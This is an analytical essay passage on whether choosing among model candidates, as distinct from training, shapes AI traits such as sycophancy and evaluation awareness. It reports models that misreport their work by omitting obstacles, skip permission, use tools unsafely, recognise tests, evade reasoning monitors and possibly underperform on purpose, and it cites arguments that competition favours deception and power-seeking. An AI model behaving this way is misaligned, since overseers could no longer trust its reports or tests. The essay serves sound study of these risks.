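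The sycophancy came from gradient training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Selection failed to remove the trait and may even have favoured it.

OpenAI's trials with users also counted thumbs-up ratings. Training had already pushed the model towards winning such ratings, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was good in other ways, as in MacDermott's example.

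After withdrawing the update, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which brought back all of that version's weights and, with them, any traits nobody had measured. But OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its review, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to the company's training techniques and to the standing instructions the model receives. If later models flattered people less, any of these changes could be responsible. OpenAI's account covers behaviour but doesn't identify which circuits produced the flattery or whether later models still have them.

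### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times story cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

The Greek news site reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that GPT-6.1 was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking the user's permission before going ahead with work. It sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a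 model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle.

Such a trade-off could produce a correlated response. If the checkpoints that persist through obstacles also tend to ignore limits, a team that selects for finished tasks will get more of both. But OpenAI compared one new model with its predecessor, and training alone could have changed both traits. To see whether selection contributed, we would need to know how the two traits varied among the candidates for GPT-6.1.

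OpenAI reportedly kept GPT-6.1's base model for further reinforcement learning. If so, cancelling the release discarded only what later training had added, and a circuit that had formed in the base model could carry over to the next attempt.

OpenAI has since published system cards (reports on a model's abilities and safety tests) for two more models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The model's name doesn't show whether it shares weights with the cancelled Astra. In the earlier GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), Sol was the flagship, Terra a cheaper model and Luna the fastest, so these names indicate a model's place in the product range.

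GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work, but doesn't report whether OpenAI built it from GPT-6.1's base. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This fault resembles the dishonest reporting that was one reason OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 instead.

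GPT-6.2 may have inherited the fault through shared weights. Or its own training may have produced the fault, because rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks can teach it to hide problems whatever weights it starts from. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by applying the same post-training to an unrelated base model. If that model developed the fault too, the training would be enough to explain it, and rejecting individual models would do little to prevent it.

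### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Selection could unintentionally increase this trait. Suppose checkpoint A misbehaves in 10% of tasks and never recognises a test, so it fails 10% of its safety tests. Checkpoint B misbehaves in 15% of ordinary tasks, but it recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it fails only 7.5%. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the lower failure rate will choose B, which is worse in ordinary use and better at recognising tests.

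Gradient training can have the same effect, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can still earn the reward for good behaviour. An increase from one generation to the next is therefore not evidence of selection in particular.

According to passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi argues that similar alignment scores are less reassuring when a model recognises more of its tests. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 underperformed on biology tests because it recognised them. In OpenAI's biology tests, the model did slightly better on the harder ones and slightly worse on the easier ones, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain this disagreement.

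Signs of test awareness in a model's behaviour don't show how its internals have changed. The model might recognise tests more often, or it might recognise them as often as before and mention it more.

For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, published in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal features at earlier and later points in post-training, using scenarios from tests for misbehaviour. Some of the features that had grown most were related to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed representations linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

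Studying the effect of selection requires internal measurements like this one, but this one compares stages of a single model's training. A feature can grow during a run without anyone choosing between rival models, so gradient training on that run's data is the simplest explanation. Selection could have added to the effect if Anthropic had several final candidates and kept one with unusually strong features of this kind. To find out, its researchers would have to measure the same features in the candidates they rejected.

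Comparisons between generations also depend on the tests staying the same. In September 2026, after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's new results to its system card. It also corrected some of the model's health benchmark scores because of a configuration error. Anyone who compared the original scores with a later model's results on the new tests could mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models.

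### Is this natural selection?

Some writers argue that competition between AI models already amounts to natural selection. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that evolution needs things that get copied, which he called replicators, and that these need not be genes. Richard Lewontin, another biologist, held that for a population to evolve by natural selection, its members must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and variants must reproduce at different rates.

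Model lines seem to meet all three conditions. Candidates differ, and companies build on some and drop others. New models inherit weights, outputs or recipes from old ones. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power, even if no developer wanted this. The GPT-4o update gives the argument some support, because users' approval counted in favour of a version that flattered them.

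Critics of the comparison with animal evolution reply that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so lasting change in a species depends mainly on which genes survive. A model's learning, however, can pass directly to its successor. Critics add that developers put far more effort into training models than into choosing between them. On this view, anyone explaining a model's trait should look at its training before asking which rivals it beat.

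This is a good objection to treating selection as the main cause of a model's traits, but selection can still matter. If training passes on more of what a parent model learned, it also passes on more of whatever made that parent different from the models it was chosen over.

People also choose models on purpose, which makes the process look more like Belyaev's fox breeding than natural selection. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update that its trial users had liked and cancelled a model that was more capable than its predecessor. Competition could still act like natural selection on the companies themselves, because a company that repeatedly gives up popular or capable models may lose to one that doesn't. But there are only a few leading companies, and each has had few generations of models, so luck could easily outweigh a slight advantage.

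It is also unclear what counts as reproduction. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the company had to run many copies of the model to serve them. Those copies all had the same weights, and running more of them didn't give the model more successors. Customers also choose a product partly for its price, its brand or the software around it, so a model can sell well for reasons unrelated to its internals.

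Selection can shift an internal trait far only if it favours that trait round after round. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. The developers highlighted 231 benchmarks in their announcements, of which 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. If developers also chose their checkpoints using such a changing set of tests, the effects on unmeasured traits might often cancel out. But developers may use different tests internally. A few science, coding and mathematics benchmarks were also widely used, and could favour the same abilities in many model lines.

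Lewontin's conditions are probably met, then, but this says little about how much selection has changed.

### Why the records can't isolate selection

Suppose a circuit has a strength of 5 in one released model and 8 in the next. If the candidates for the second model averaged 8, the whole increase came from training. If they averaged 5, it came from choosing a candidate with a strength of 8. If they averaged 9, training raised the strength by 4 and the choice lowered it by 1. The two released models would look the same in all three cases, so a researcher would have to measure the rejected candidates to tell which case occurred.

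Companies rarely publish those candidates, and they change many other things between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Bloomberg reported that before GPT-6.2, OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That change alone could explain a difference between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

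Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every variant a company submits and limit how many it can test at once, to three, for example. Published scores would show how strongly companies select, but not what happens inside the models. A company could also measure one internal trait in all its final candidates and publish the winner's value beside the average, without releasing any weights. If it did this for every release with the same measurement, outsiders could calculate how much of the change in that trait came from choosing among the candidates.
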